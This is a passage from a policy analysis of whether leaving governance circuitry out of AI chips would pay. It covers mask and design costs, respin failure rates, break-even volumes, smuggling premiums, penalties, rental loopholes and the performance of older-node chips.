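Masks make up 38 per cent of the cost at 40 nm, about half at 28 nm and two-thirds at 16 nm. Back-end work costs twice as much at 16 nm as at 28 nm because multiple patterning makes the layout harder. The most expensive licence is for the fast link. The part of the link that drives signals off the chip costs $510,000 at 28 nm and $775,000 at 16 nm.

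Two other chips in the same study show the extremes of how much masks contribute to fixed cost. A Bitcoin-mining chip repeats a small circuit hundreds of times and needs almost no licensed blocks, so at 16 nm masks account for nearly 90 per cent of its $6.5 million fixed cost. A video-conversion chip at 180 nm has a fixed cost of $2.3 million, of which masks are only $105,000 and licences, labour and software make up the other 95 per cent. Mask price is therefore a good guide to the fixed cost of a simple chip on a new process, but not of a complicated chip on an old one. An AI processor has many repeated units, like the Bitcoin chip, but it also needs fast connections to memory and to other processors.

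For a small deep-learning chip at 28 nm, the rest of the design costs about as much as the masks, so the premise that it "adds little" is false. But the total is still only a few million dollars, which is low enough to support the argument from cheap masks.

A chip with more distinct gates costs more to lay out. The model implies about $0.33 of back-end labour and software for each distinct gate at 28 nm and about $0.67 at 16 nm. The deep-learning chip's unit has 1.5 million gates, so this work costs $0.5 million at 28 nm. For a chip with 100 million distinct gates, it would cost $33 million at 28 nm and $67 million at 16 nm, excluding licences, testing and masks. Whether the total is a few million dollars or many tens of millions therefore depends on how much of the chip engineers can copy from one well-tested unit.

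Actual budgets suggest that the model's cost estimate is somewhat low. Lankshear estimates that licensing, development and qualification cost several times as much as the masks, and sometimes low tens of times as much. He describes two projects from late 2016. An automotive chip at 130 nm cost $1.4 million, including $392,000 to qualify it for use in cars. A 65 nm chip for a wearable medical sensor, with a radio and a processor on the same die, cost $5.3 million, more than ten times his price for a 65 nm mask set. At 28 nm, other costs of three to twenty times the mask price would come to $4.5 million to $30 million. A copier making chips for its own use could avoid some of these costs, including formal qualification.

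### Why industry estimates are so much higher

The best-known industry figures come from the consulting firm International Business Strategies (IBS), which in 2018 put the cost of a 5 nm chip at $542.2 million. Its estimate for a 28 nm chip was $51 million, about twelve times the cost of Khazraee and colleagues' deep-learning chip at the same node.

Semiconductor Engineering compared IBS's 2018 chart with one from 2014 and found that the estimate for 28 nm had fallen from about $85 million to $51 million, and the estimate for 16/14 nm from about $310 million to $106 million. Similar cuts would bring the estimate for a 5 nm chip down to about $280 million and for a 7 nm chip to about $160 million. Either IBS overestimated the cost of new nodes or design becomes much cheaper as a node matures. In the second case, a copier could save money by waiting.

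There are good reasons to expect some real fall in design costs as a node ages. The first companies on a node have to measure how its new transistors behave and build models for the design software. Marc Swinnen of the engineering-software company Ansys said that early customers get unfinished tools to work by using "a sufficient mass of people" and that suppliers then automate the manual steps. Later designers benefit from this work, so someone copying a 28 nm chip in 2026 would be using tools and methods that engineers have refined for about fifteen years.

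Software accounts for another large part of the gap, though nobody outside IBS can say how large. Frank Schirrmeister, then at the chip-component firm Arteris, asked whether the published figures included all the software, how much of the circuit was new and whether the company had to buy an emulator, a machine that imitates a chip before it is made. Khazraee and colleagues allow six person-months for cloud software. That might be enough for a chip that runs one kind of neural network, but a general AI processor needs a compiler, math libraries and years of bug fixes. Lankshear thinks software and tools are probably the biggest investment in most projects. The designer of a governed chip already has that software and could use it unchanged on a variant. A copier would have to write its own or make its chip behave enough like the original to run existing programs.

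Verification also grows with the design, because a larger chip takes longer to simulate and needs more test cases, which require more servers. Among people working on IC/ASIC projects (integrated circuits, including chips customised for one application), Siemens found in 2026 that verification took an average of 49 per cent of project time.

Company accounts provide a check on the consultants' estimates. Innovium, a start-up that made chips for data-centre network switches, spent $150 million to reach its first product, according to Ilyadis. It raised $402 million and had $145 million left when Marvell bought it in 2021, so it had spent about $257 million. That covered three generations of chips, the last made at 7 nm, and everything else the company did. The total is far below what IBS' unadjusted figures would imply for three advanced chips, but dozens of times the cost of Khazraee and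 colleagues' deep-learning chip.

Reuse explains much of the rest. Arm, which licenses processor designs, said that one partner saved 80 engineering years on a high-end chip by starting from Arm's pre-integrated blocks. At the 2016 front-end salary with overheads, that is about $15 million of labour. Semiconductor Engineering concluded that no chip has ever cost as much as the published estimates, because nobody designs one from scratch, but that they are of the right order of magnitude at the leading edge.

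The high estimates are a poor guide to what Nvidia would pay for a variant of its own processor, because Nvidia can reuse its existing work. They are a better guide to what a new company would pay to match that processor. An established chipmaker outside the reach of a mandate would pay something in between, since it has its own blocks, software and experienced engineers.

### How often the first version fails

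All these figures assume that the chip works. A spin is one round of making masks, manufacturing chips and testing them, and most designs need more than one before they are ready for production. The main source on this is a survey of engineers that Siemens runs every two years with the market-research firm Wilson Research Group. The engineers report whether their project achieved first-silicon success, meaning that the first spin was good enough for production.

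Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that 5 per cent of respondents working on IC/ASIC projects achieved first-silicon success in 2026, down from 14.4 per cent in 2024. The rate was 32 per cent in the 2020 survey (Siemens, *Part 12*, 2021) and 24 per cent in 2022. Earlier surveys had usually found about 30 per cent.

Siemens's *2026 Functional Verification Study* had 604 participants, but 284 of them worked on FPGAs, chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture. The IC/ASIC figure is based on the other 320, so 5 per cent is about 16 people. Many participants worked on processors, GPUs and AI accelerators, which makes the results more relevant to ungoverned AI chips but may also make them worse than the industry average.

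Part of the long decline may come from a change in who answered the survey. According to Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, the company recruited participants from industry lists, including its own training site's members, from 2007 to 2022. In 2024 it switched to a sample provider that screened people for relevant experience. Siemens warns against treating the results from before and after the switch as coming from the same population. Comparing 2024 with 2026 should be safer, but Siemens' *FPGA Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) described that year's 597 participants as drawn from several industry lists, which does not match the later account. The fall from 14.4 to 5 per cent is probably too large to be an accident of sampling, but its exact size is doubtful. Siemens also sells verification software, so it has an interest in the problem looking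 serious, although it said in 2024 that it had excluded its own customer list.

Design mistakes are the most common cause of respins. *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*, on the chip-industry site SemiWiki, reported that engineers in the 2022 survey attributed about half of failures to logic or functional flaws. Faults in analogue circuits came next, then power consumption, clocking and yield. Schirrmeister, by then at the design-software company Synopsys, said of the 2024 results that 70 per cent of respins came from design errors due to specification changes. In 2026 Siemens also found that firmware, safety, security and timing contributed. Harry Foster, who leads the study, cautioned that the data did not point to any single explanation for the decline.

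These causes would affect a designer and a copier differently. A designer that leaves a function out of a working chip has a fixed specification and a tested starting point, so it avoids many of the changes that lead to respins. Leaving out governance circuitry may even remove a cause of respins, since it is a security feature and engineers in the 2020 survey cited security features as a cause of 10 per cent of respins. A copier's specification is also fixed, since the governed chip already exists, but the copier may not know all of it. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* places the hardest failures at the boundaries between hardware, firmware, workloads and power, where each part can pass its own tests and the product still fails. A copier would find the details of those boundaries hard to learn from the outside.

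Experience also affects the risk of failure. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that first-silicon success has fallen especially sharply among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips and now design their own. A copier new to chip design would be in a similar position. Choosing an old node would make each failure less expensive but might not prevent one. Semiconductor Engineering's *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg* argues that there are too few leading-edge designs to account for the industry's falling success rate, so ordinary projects must be failing more often as well.

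A failed first spin is usually repairable, because engineers learn from the first chips and fix what they find. Projects need far fewer than the twenty spins they would average if each had an independent 5 per cent chance of success. Some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, Schirrmeister said, so a second spin may be part of the schedule. A group that wanted chips only for its own use might also tolerate faults that a commercial customer would reject, and could work around some of them in software.

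### What extra spins add to the budget

Two or three spins is a reasonable planning assumption for a new chip. Let F be the cost of the design and its first spin, M the price of a mask set, and W the price of a batch of 25 test wafers. Suppose that finding and fixing the faults after each spin costs a tenth of F. The total for n spins is then

F + (n − 1) × (M + W + F/10)

At 28 nm, Khazraee and colleagues' model puts F at $4.3 million, M at about $1.5 million and W at about $0.1 million. Each extra spin adds $2 million, so the chip costs $6.3 million after two spins and $8.4 million after three. No comparable model exists for a 3 nm chip, so the best available starting point is the discounted 5 nm estimate of $280 million, which is probably too low. With masks at $15 million, each extra spin adds about $44 million, bringing the total to $324 million after two spins and $368 million after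 three.

The table extends the calculation to both kinds of respin. The lower figures use the starting points above. The higher figures use IBS's $51 million for 28 nm and its original $542 million for 5 nm, along with $40 million for 3 nm masks. A full respin from the designer's own files costs the same as one extra spin, because the work resembles fixing a fault.

| Route | 28 nm, one spin | 28 nm, three spins | 3 nm, one spin | 3 nm, three spins |
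|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal-only respin | $0.6 million | $1.7 million | $9 million | $27 million |
| Full respin from the designer's files | $2–7 million | $6–20 million | $44–95 million | $131–285 million |
| New design by a copier | $4–51 million | $8–64 million | $280–542 million | $368–732 million |

Three spins double the cost of a cheap 28 nm chip but add only about a third to the cost of a 3 nm design, because the original design work is so much more expensive at 3 nm. The 3 nm maker still loses far more money, since each failure costs ten to twenty times the whole budget of the small 28 nm chip.

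These figures probably overstate the cost of later spins, since many repairs need only new wiring masks. Reed noted that, for about the same money, a customer can skip the trial shuttle run, buy a full mask set at once and revise the wiring layers if something is wrong. If the second and third spins changed only the wiring layers, the cheap 28 nm chip would cost about $5.5 million and the 3 nm design about $300 million.

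The 28 nm respin figures would matter only if a mandate covered chips made at that node. For today's AI processors, the relevant comparison is between a designer's metal-only respin at 3 nm, which costs around $9 million, and a copier's weaker chip at 28 nm, which costs between $4 million and $64 million.

Delay may deter a company copying the chip more than the cost of another mask set. If the factory takes four months to produce each spin and engineers need two more months to test the chips and correct the design, two extra spins add a year. In that time, the governed chips would have advanced by most of a generation.

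### Whether AI has made chip design cheaper

Design work is the largest cost of copying a leading-edge chip. If AI tools did most of that work, mask prices would be a much better measure of what an ungoverned variant costs.

Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8 per cent of the 604 participants in the 2026 survey used AI in verification beyond trials and pilot projects, but only 9 per cent described it as broadly integrated across their work. The study also records worries about incorrect results and about tools whose reasoning engineers cannot follow. In the same survey, first-silicon success fell to its lowest level, verification still took half of project time, and most projects were late.

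The survey cannot rule out that AI is already saving money. A chip that reached production in 2026 may have started in 2024 or earlier, when the tools were much weaker. Companies might also use the time they save to design more chips, or more complicated ones, as the jump in the number of projects that Graham described suggests. Some of the savings on labour also go into computing. Schirrmeister noted that AI tools encourage engineers to explore many more versions of a layout, each of which takes computer time.

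Suppliers make larger claims. *Siemens EDA Says AI Can Cut Chip Design Time*, on the trade site Design & Reuse, gives a reduction of up to ten times in its headline. In July Siemens (2026) announced AI agents, developed with Nvidia, that carry out long design tasks and check their own work against conventional engineering software. It promised faster and better results but gave no figure for the cost of a finished chip. There appears to be no public, independent measurement of a fall in total design cost.

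Labour and design software account for about $1.1 million of the 28 nm deep-learning chip's $4.3 million cost. Cutting them to a tenth would lower the total to about $3.3 million, a saving of less than a quarter. The masks and licensed blocks would still have to be paid for, and AI would reduce the licence bill only if it could design reliable replacements for the blocks.

The effect at the leading edge would be much greater. Suppose that the $280 million starting figure includes $40 million for masks and that AI cuts everything else to a tenth. The copier's first spin would then cost $64 million, nearly two-thirds of it for masks. If the masks cost only $15 million, the total would be about $42 million. A copier would pay roughly what the designer pays today for a full respin of its own chip.

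The minimum cost would then be close to the cost of the masks, with one set needed for each spin. Three full spins would need $4.5 million of masks at 28 nm and between $45 million and $120 million at 3 nm. AI could lower those totals by catching more mistakes before tape-out, but the survey results up to 2026 show no sign of that yet.

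## When leaving the circuitry out would pay

The third premise of the argument from cheap masks is that someone will leave out governance circuitry if doing so is cheap. Whether anyone would depends on what they gain and how many chips share the fixed cost. A $4.3 million design costs $21,500 per chip for a laboratory that needs 200 chips, but $21.50 per chip for a company that needs 200,000.

### A break-even rule

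Suppose somebody wants to replace V governed chips with an ungoverned variant.

- F is the variant's fixed cost, which covers design, masks and any respins.
- d is the extra cost per chip of using an older node, including the additional silicon and electricity that the same work takes.
- p is the chance of a penalty and L is its size per chip, so pL is the expected penalty per chip.
- b is the gain per chip from escaping the rule.

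The total cost is F + V(d + pL) and the total gain is Vb. Dividing both by V shows that leaving the circuitry out pays when

F/V + d + pL < b

The break-even number of chips is therefore F / (b − d − pL). If d and pL together are at least as large as b, leaving the circuitry out would not pay at any order size, even if masks were free.

F includes only what the maker spends because of the rule. A company that was going to design its own AI processor anyway, in a country with no mandate, pays nothing extra to leave the circuitry out. Many companies have commercial reasons to design one. Khazraee and colleagues use a "two-for-two" test, under which a data-centre operator at least breaks even on its own chip if it already spends more than twice the chip's fixed cost on the computation and the chip at least halves the cost of each operation. Their example is a video company that spends $30 million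 a year on converting files and could develop a chip for $10 million. An AI company that passes this test might build a chip without governance circuitry for commercial reasons alone.

### How many chips it takes

The simplest case sets d and pL to zero, which makes the variant look more attractive than it is, especially if it is made at 28 nm. The table uses four values of F. Two are the costs of a small new chip at 28 nm and a metal-only respin at 3 nm. The third, $100 million, is an illustrative figure for a new chip at the leading edge, and the fourth is the discounted industry estimate for a 5 nm chip. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2022 that start-ups it had worked with spent $50 million to $75 million on a complete 7 nm chip, including software, so $100 million is plausible for a frugal company.

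| Fixed cost F | Cost per chip, 1,000 chips | Cost per chip, 10,000 chips | Cost per chip, 100,000 chips | Break-even volume if b = $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.3 million (new 28 nm chip) | $4,300 | $430 | $43 | 4,300 |
| $9 million (3 nm metal-only respin) | $9,000 | $900 | $90 | 9,000 |
| $100 million (new leading-edge chip) | $100,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 | 100,000 |
| $280 million (new 5 nm chip) | $280,000 | $28,000 | $2,800 | 280,000 |

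If escaping the rule is worth $1,000 a chip, a maker who needs 2,000 chips loses money on any of these designs, while one who needs 500,000 gains from all of them. Whether the design costs $4.3 million or $100 million determines if leaving the circuitry out pays only for makers who need between 4,300 and 100,000 chips. A higher value per chip lowers both ends of that range by the same factor, so at $10,000 a chip it runs from 430 to 10,000.

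Buyers at the upper end of the range may prefer the leading-edge variant even when the one that is cheaper to develop would also pay. The leading-edge variant costs $95.7 million more to develop but saves d on every chip, so it is cheaper overall once V exceeds $95.7 million divided by d. That threshold is about 96,000 chips if d is $1,000 and about 9,600 if d is $10,000.

Masks alone matter even less at these volumes. A 3 nm mask set at $15 million to $40 million adds $150 to $400 to the cost of each chip in a run of 100,000, and a tenth of that in a run of a million. By comparison, a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 processors sells for about $550,000 in the United States, or $69,000 per processor.

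### Why mask prices would not stop large buyers

As V grows, F/V shrinks towards zero and the condition for leaving the circuitry out becomes d + pL < b. Mask prices drop out of the calculation, and the decision depends on the variant's performance, the risk of punishment and the burden of the governance rule.

Mask and respin costs are small compared with what the largest AI companies spend. Meta's capital spending, most of it on servers and data centres, was about $39 billion in 2024, or more than $100 million a day. Nvidia spent $12.9 billion on research and development in the financial year that ended in January 2025, or about $35 million a day, so a $9 million respin would equal roughly six hours of that spending. Both companies have spent more since. Even $732 million, the highest estimate for a new 3 nm chip after three spins, is less than 2 per cent of Meta's capital spending in 2024.

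Companies far smaller than Meta could also afford a variant. Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the centre of the smuggling scandal in Washington, bought about $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to *WP*, The Insider's Russian-language summary of a Washington Post investigation. A fixed cost of $100 million would have added about 2 per cent to that bill. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* repeats the allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. Even a fixed cost of $280 million, spread over two million chips, would come to $140 each.

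High mask prices mainly deter buyers who need only a few hundred or a few thousand chips, such as a small company or a university. If Meta or Nvidia complied with a mandate to include governance circuitry, the price of leading-edge masks would not be the reason.

### What smugglers' prices say about the gain

Nobody has measured b, and it is the least certain number in the rule. The best public evidence is what Chinese buyers pay for processors that US rules keep from them. Reporters have followed the price of the eight-chip B300 server for about a year:

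- Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) reported for Reuters in April, citing four unnamed industry sources.
- Thubron, in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, gives figures that Chinese traders supplied to the Financial Times in June.
- Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* covers the Washington Post's visit in November to an electronics market in Shenzhen, where a correspondent asked sellers for quotes.
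- Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026) draws on three resellers who spoke to the South China Morning Post.

The premium per chip in the table is the Chinese price minus the US price, divided by eight. The last column is the number of chips at which that premium would repay $100 million.

| Date | Price in China | Price in the US | Premium per chip | Chips to repay $100 million | Source |
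|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $0.59 million | $0.5 million | $11,000 | 9,000 | Pan and colleagues |
| April 2026 | $1 million | $0.55 million | $56,000 | 1,800 | Pan and colleagues |
| June 2026 | $1.1 million | $0.4 million | $88,000 | 1,100 | Thubron |
| November 2026 | $3–3.4 million | $0.5–0.6 million | $300,000–363,000 | 280–330 | Tom's Hardware |
| Early December 2026 | $3 million | $0.77–1.2 million | $225,000–279,000 | 360–440 | Freedom Bunker |

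If b were really $300,000, almost any variant would pay, but the prices are unreliable. Many are asking prices, which may be higher than what buyers paid. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* notes that nobody had verified the online listings and that people in the trade warned of middlemen and scammers. US prices also differ by a factor of three between sources, which alone changes the November premium by up to $100,000 a chip.

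The premium also depends heavily on enforcement. It rose after US prosecutors in March charged a co-founder of Supermicro, which builds servers with Nvidia chips, and again after new export rules in November. Two years earlier, at least one kind of access carried no premium. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* reported that Chinese data centres rented out a server with eight A100 processors for $6 an hour, compared with about $10 in the United States. A large supply of ungoverned variants would presumably push the premium down again, so the first thousand chips might each earn far more than the hundred-thousandth.

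A more basic problem is that these buyers were paying for chips they could not legally get at all. No mandate for governance circuitry was in force, so they cannot have paid the premium to avoid one. The premium also covered bribes, freight, middlemen's profits and the risk of arrest, some of which a buyer of ungoverned chips might still have to pay for.

For a location-reporting rule, a better estimate of b is the smuggler's average loss per chip. Suppose the reports let the authorities recover or disable one smuggled chip in ten, and each chip is worth $375,000, an eighth of the $3 million server price. Then b is $37,500, so a $9 million respin would pay for itself after 240 chips and a $100 million design after about 2,700. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and b changes in proportion to it. A smuggler also could not order the respin, because it requires the designer's files.

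The prices do show that some buyers will accept worse products to get around a rule. Nvidia told Reuters that it provides no service or support for diverted systems, yet buyers paid double the US price for them. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported in June that servers with the five-year-old A100 had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000. This is some support for the idea that people would buy a slower ungoverned chip, but the A100 has an advantage over a copier's 28 nm chip because it is made at 7 nm and runs Nvidia's software.

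### What compliance costs chipmakers

A company that sells chips openly would save the cost of the circuitry by leaving it out, and would keep any customers who object to it.

Chipmakers have called that cost high without giving a figure. In a statement reproduced in DQIndia's *Semiconductor Industry Association statement on Chip Security Act*, the association described the required features as "complex, costly, and unproven". CCIA and other trade associations warned in a letter that the Act "could come at too great a cost". The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) did not estimate it either. Under the budget law CBO applies, new conditions on an export licence do not count as costs imposed on private companies, so its estimate covers only the duty of some other firms to supply information on request.

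Supporters of the Act say the cost is close to zero. The CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group, argues that checking a chip's location by timing its replies needs only a software update, because modern GPUs can already prove their identity to a remote party. If that is right, the rule would add no circuitry for chipmakers to leave out.

If a mandate did require extra circuits, leaving them out might save roughly $10 on a processor like the B300, which contains two very large dies. At $30,000 a wafer and about 60 such dies per wafer, each die costs about $500 to make, so governance circuitry that took up 1 per cent of the area would cost $5 per die. The saving would repay the $4.3 million design only after 430,000 chips. A metal-only respin would not save the $10, because the unused circuits would stay on the die.

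Avoiding lost sales could be worth more. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says Nvidia's main worry is that foreign customers will stop trusting its products and that it will lose market share. Suppose one customer in fifty refused chips that report their location, and the chipmaker made half of each processor's $69,000 price in profit. The lost profit would average about $690 a chip, and a $9 million respin would pay for itself after about 13,000 chips. Nvidia sells far more than that, so on these numbers the fixed cost would not stop it from offering an ungoverned version, though it would still have to weigh the penalties.

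### How penalties change the result

US export law already allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction. If a mandate used the same scale, the fine for a $69,000 processor could reach $138,000. A 1 per cent chance of that fine gives a pL of nearly $1,400, more than the illustrative gain of $1,000, so leaving the circuitry out would not pay at any volume. For a smuggled chip worth $375,000, the maximum fine is $750,000, and it would take about a 40 per cent chance of that fine to cancel a gain of $300,000.

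Congress has been trying to raise p, the chance of detection. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines resulting from their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. An engineer who reported an illegal order of 1,000 processors could receive $14 million to $41 million if the government collected the maximum fine of $138,000 on each. That reward is several times the cost of developing the small 28 nm chip. The office of Mike Rounds, the South Dakota senator who introduced the bill, said reports had identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals worth more than $100 million each, so large fines are conceivable. The chance of detecting a secretly made chip may differ from that of detecting a smuggled one.

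### Cheaper ways round a rule

Even when leaving the circuitry out would be profitable, a buyer may have a cheaper way to get around the rule. Smuggling and renting avoid the fixed cost, so they suit buyers who need few chips.

A smuggler's customer can buy as little as one server. At the late-2025 premium of $11,000 a chip, 1,000 processors would have cost $11 million more than in the United States, while developing a leading-edge variant would have cost $100 million. Smuggling stayed cheaper up to about 9,000 chips. At the premiums in the last two rows of the price table, 1,000 processors cost an extra $225 million to $363 million. A copier might pay about that much to design a new leading-edge processor, and could keep making chips from the same masks. The comparison assumes that the copier can make each chip for no more than the governed chip's US price and can find a foundry to do it.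 The second assumption is much harder to satisfy.

Renting used to be cheaper still. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), US rules barred Chinese companies from buying the leading AI processors but did not clearly stop them from renting the same processors abroad, and data centres in Southeast Asia grew to meet the demand. At $7.19 an hour, the late-November US rate that Freedom Bunker quotes, renting one B300 continuously for a year costs about $63,000. Chinese customers' contracts are private, but if those customers paid roughly what others did, getting round the export rule cost them almost nothing extra.

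That changed on 19 November 2026, when a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will give companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 processors, an older generation than the B300. The limit applies to the combined computing power of "linked data centers" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026), so a customer cannot avoid it by splitting work between connected sites.

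Prices have since fallen in some places outside China. Stan (2026), in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reported that thousands of B300s had gone up for sale after the rule. Multi-year rents for some processors reportedly fell 30 to 40 per cent within weeks, mostly in Southeast Asia. In China, one reseller said B300 rents had risen nearly 10 per cent since mid-November.

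A customer that needs fewer than 750 processors may still be able to rent them abroad, although BIS maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited this. Such a customer has little reason to build a chip. Over 750 chips, the $4.3 million design costs $5,700 per chip and the $100 million design costs $133,000 per chip. The November rule most affects customers who need thousands of processors, and they can also spread the cost of a variant over the most chips.

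## What chips from older nodes can do

An ungoverned variant is useful only if it can do enough of the work that the governance rule covers. In the break-even rule, d is the extra cost of doing one governed chip's work on an older node. At 28 nm, d may be small for jobs that need mostly arithmetic, but it may exceed the gain from escaping governance for jobs that need fast memory. Matching 10,000 of Nvidia's newest processors would take roughly two million or more 28 nm chips and hundreds of megawatts of power.

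The penalty also differs between training and inference. Training adjusts an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and in a large run thousands of chips exchange results for weeks. Inference runs the finished model, and separate groups of chips can serve separate users.

### What a cost model predicts

Khazraee and colleagues modelled whole servers as well as design costs. For each node, they searched for the die size, voltage and number of chips that gave the lowest total cost of ownership, which covers the hardware, its electricity, and the data centre's power supply, land and interest. The table shows the figures for their deep-learning server per trillion operations a second.

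| | 40 nm | 28 nm | 16 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 19.6 W | 7.4 W | 2.7 W |
| Server hardware | $20.25 | $13.25 | $6.30 |
| Total cost of ownership | $100.40 | $44.28 | $17.78 |
| Power relative to 16 nm | 7.2 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Total cost relative to 16 nm | 5.6 | 2.5 | 1 |

Much of the power gap arises because Khazraee and colleagues held the clock at about 600 MHz on every node so that the service would respond quickly, and older transistors need a higher voltage to reach that speed. The 16 nm chip runs at 0.615 volts, the 28 nm chip at 0.9 and the 40 nm chip at 1.285. Energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage, so voltage alone makes the 28 nm chip use (0.9/0.615)² = 2.1 times as much energy as the 16 nm one. At each node's normal voltage, their general scaling figures give an energy penalty of 2.2 times for 28 nm and 3.2 times for 40 nm. A maker that didn't need quick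 responses could save power by running older chips more slowly and buying more of them.

These are models from 2016, and the frontier has since moved from 16 nm to 3 nm and 2 nm. *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) points out that later gains have been uneven. According to a Cadence blog post on the paper, energy per operation improved by an average of only 2.6 times between 45 nm and 7 nm. The energy needed to read on-chip memory improved by 1.3 to 2.4 times. The energy needed to read separate memory chips improved by 6.3 times, but that gain came from better packaging, which a chipmaker could in principle combine with older logic.

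### Google's first TPU

Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a 28 nm chip, provides a check on the model. Google began using it in 2015 to run neural networks for services such as search and translation. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) report in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* that a team designed, built and deployed the chip in 15 months. Its main circuit performs 65,536 multiplications and as many additions in each clock cycle, or 92 trillion operations a second at 700 MHz.

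The table compares the TPU with two Nvidia processors, the 4 nm B200 and Rubin, which was in full production by November 2026. The B200's figures come from Lenovo's product guide and Nvidia's DGX B200 page, and Rubin's from Nvidia's Vera Rubin page.

| | First TPU | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 92 trillion | 4,500 trillion | 17,500 trillion |
| 16-bit floating-point operations per second | none | 2,250 trillion | 4,000 trillion |
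| Attached memory | 8 GB | 180 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 34 GB/s | 7,700 GB/s | 19,200 GB/s |
| Direct links to other processors | none | 1,800 GB/s | 3,000 GB/s |
| Power, chip alone | 75 W | 1,000 W | – |
| Power, with a share of the server or site | 215 W | 1,790 W | 2,500 W |

The B200 does 49 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as the TPU. Per watt, it does 3.7 times as much if you count only the chips' power, and 5.9 times as much if you count the whole server's. Rubin does about 16 times as much per watt, although its power figure covers a whole site, including cooling, and its 8-bit rate is for floating-point numbers.

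The design of a chip can matter as much as its node. On Google's own applications, the TPU ran 15 to 30 times as fast as Nvidia's K80, a general-purpose GPU also made at 28 nm. A copier that designs a chip for one job could make up some of the performance it loses by using an old node. That advantage has shrunk since 2015, because Nvidia now also designs its processors around the arithmetic that neural networks use.

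The TPU saved chip area and energy by calculating in 8-bit integers, which represent only 256 values. Engineers convert a model's weights to this format after training, usually with little loss of accuracy. Training makes many tiny adjustments to the weights, so it needs floating-point numbers, which can represent very large and very small values. According to Jouppi and colleagues, an 8-bit integer multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one. A 28 nm training chip of the same size would therefore do far fewer operations than the TPU.

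Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, recalls that the first TPU "only accelerated inference". For the second, Google added a 16-bit floating-point format and fast links between chips.

### Why memory can matter more than arithmetic

Four of the six applications that Google tested on the TPU were limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that giving the TPU the K80's faster memory would have tripled its achieved speed without changing the node.

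Language models have made this problem worse. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) divides inference into two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, and arithmetic often limits speed. During decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The chips must fetch the weights from memory again for each token, so memory bandwidth limits speed.

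Suppose a model has 70 billion one-byte weights and uses all of them for every token. A B200 can read the 70 GB in about 9 milliseconds, which limits it to about 110 tokens a second for one user. Nine first-generation TPUs could hold the model, but each would need 0.23 seconds to read its share, which limits them to about four tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token would take those nine chips less than 0.2 milliseconds, so they would spend almost all their time waiting for data from memory.

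Serving many users at once raises total output, because the chips can read the weights once to produce a token for every user. The nine TPUs would need about 1,350 simultaneous users before arithmetic became the limit, and each user would still get only four tokens a second. The chips would also have to store every user's conversation, and each TPU's 8 GB of memory would fill up long before they reached 1,350 users.

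A copier could make up much of the shortfall in memory bandwidth without a newer node. Modern AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory dies beside the processor. One stack of HBM2, a version from 2016, supplies 307 GB/s. With one stack each, the 49 TPU-class chips that match a B200's arithmetic would have a total of 15,000 GB/s, twice the B200's bandwidth. Export rules restrict HBM, but cheaper memory might be enough. Ma and Patterson list a 16 GB module of LPDDR5, a low-power memory common in phones, at 51 GB/s and 3 watts. About 150 modules, or three for each of the 49 chips, would match the B200's bandwidth and draw roughly 450 watts. If a 28 nm chip could not drive the memory at full speed, it would need more modules.

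Prices may push copiers towards ordinary memory. The price of HBM rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, while DDR4, a standard server memory, fell to about half its 2022 price by 2025. Prices for all memory jumped in 2026, but Ma and Patterson expect the long-term difference to persist. An interface to ordinary memory is also affordable to design. Khazraee and colleagues put the licences for one at about $515,000 at 28 nm.

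Chips can also avoid HBM by keeping a model's weights in SRAM, the fast memory on the processor die. Cerebras and Groq, two AI chip companies, filled very large chips with SRAM, but language models became too big to fit and both companies had to add external memory. The first TPU has 28 MB of on-chip memory, so holding a 70 GB model would take about 2,400 of these chips.

### Links between chips

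Adding chips solves the arithmetic and memory problems by spreading the work, but it also increases the total traffic between chips. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication. Suppose p chips in a square grid multiply two N × N matrices. Each chip performs N³/p multiplications and receives about 2N²/√p numbers from the others. If 49 old chips replace each modern one, the arithmetic per chip falls by a factor of 49, but the traffic per chip falls by a factor of only 7.

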